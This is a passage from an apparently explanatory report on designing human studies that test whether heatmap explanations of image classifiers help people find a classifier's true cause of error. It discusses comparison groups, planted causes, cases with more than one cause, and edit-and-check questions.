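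The comparison group also needs enough information to make the test fair. Alqaraawi and colleagues varied separately whether people saw heatmaps and whether they saw the classifier's scores, so they could measure how much each helped. Sixt and colleagues gave their comparison group a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns by the network's output. In their main study, with 240 participants, explanations based on automatically discovered concepts did worse than the grid. Images of animals altered to change the network's output did about as well as the grid overall, though they helped people identify some features more accurately. Both methods might have looked useful if the comparison group had seen nothing.

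Swapping constructed heatmaps is the closest of the less demanding options to the full design. A team could draw two heatmaps for a single classifier, one highlighting the planted cause and the other highlighting an equally plausible object that the classifier ignores. This measures the effect of faithfulness while keeping plausibility roughly constant, but it cannot show how much plausibility matters or whether people reject true explanations of strange causes.

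### When the real cause is not a single object

A planted cause is simple by design. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* acknowledges that many real bugs are probably unlike planted ones, but defends such tests as a basic sanity check. If people can't recognise a true explanation when the cause is one visible object, they are unlikely to recognise one when the cause is harder to see. Success with planted causes is weaker evidence about real failures, which may not have causes of that kind.

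Checking the photographs narrows the selection further. If the snow and the dog's pose are each enough to make the classifier answer "wolf", removing the snow alone doesn't correct the label, so the researchers discard the photograph. They would also discard one in which the error needs both the snow and the post, since removing either corrects the label. The study then contains only failures with one cause, and the researchers should report how many photographs they discarded and why.

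Some failures may have no cause that a person could name. A network adds up small contributions from thousands of pixels, and "snow" may be the nearest word for a pattern of brightness and texture that also occurs on sand or pale concrete. Even when a network predicts well, there may be more than one explanation of what drives its predictions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) used several pretrained networks to predict how people would rate the authenticity of images. The networks predicted the ratings well, but their heatmaps did not identify which cues people had used. One family of networks had succeeded mainly by tracking image quality.

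The question about removing an object still works for real failures, because an engineer can check the answers without knowing the cause in advance. The engineer can ask assessors whether opening the closed loop of a misread 5 would correct the label, then edit the digit and run the network to check their answers. If several features contribute, the engineer can ask about each one and about combinations. The results would show whether an explanation helps people predict the effect of a change, even when the failure has no single cause.
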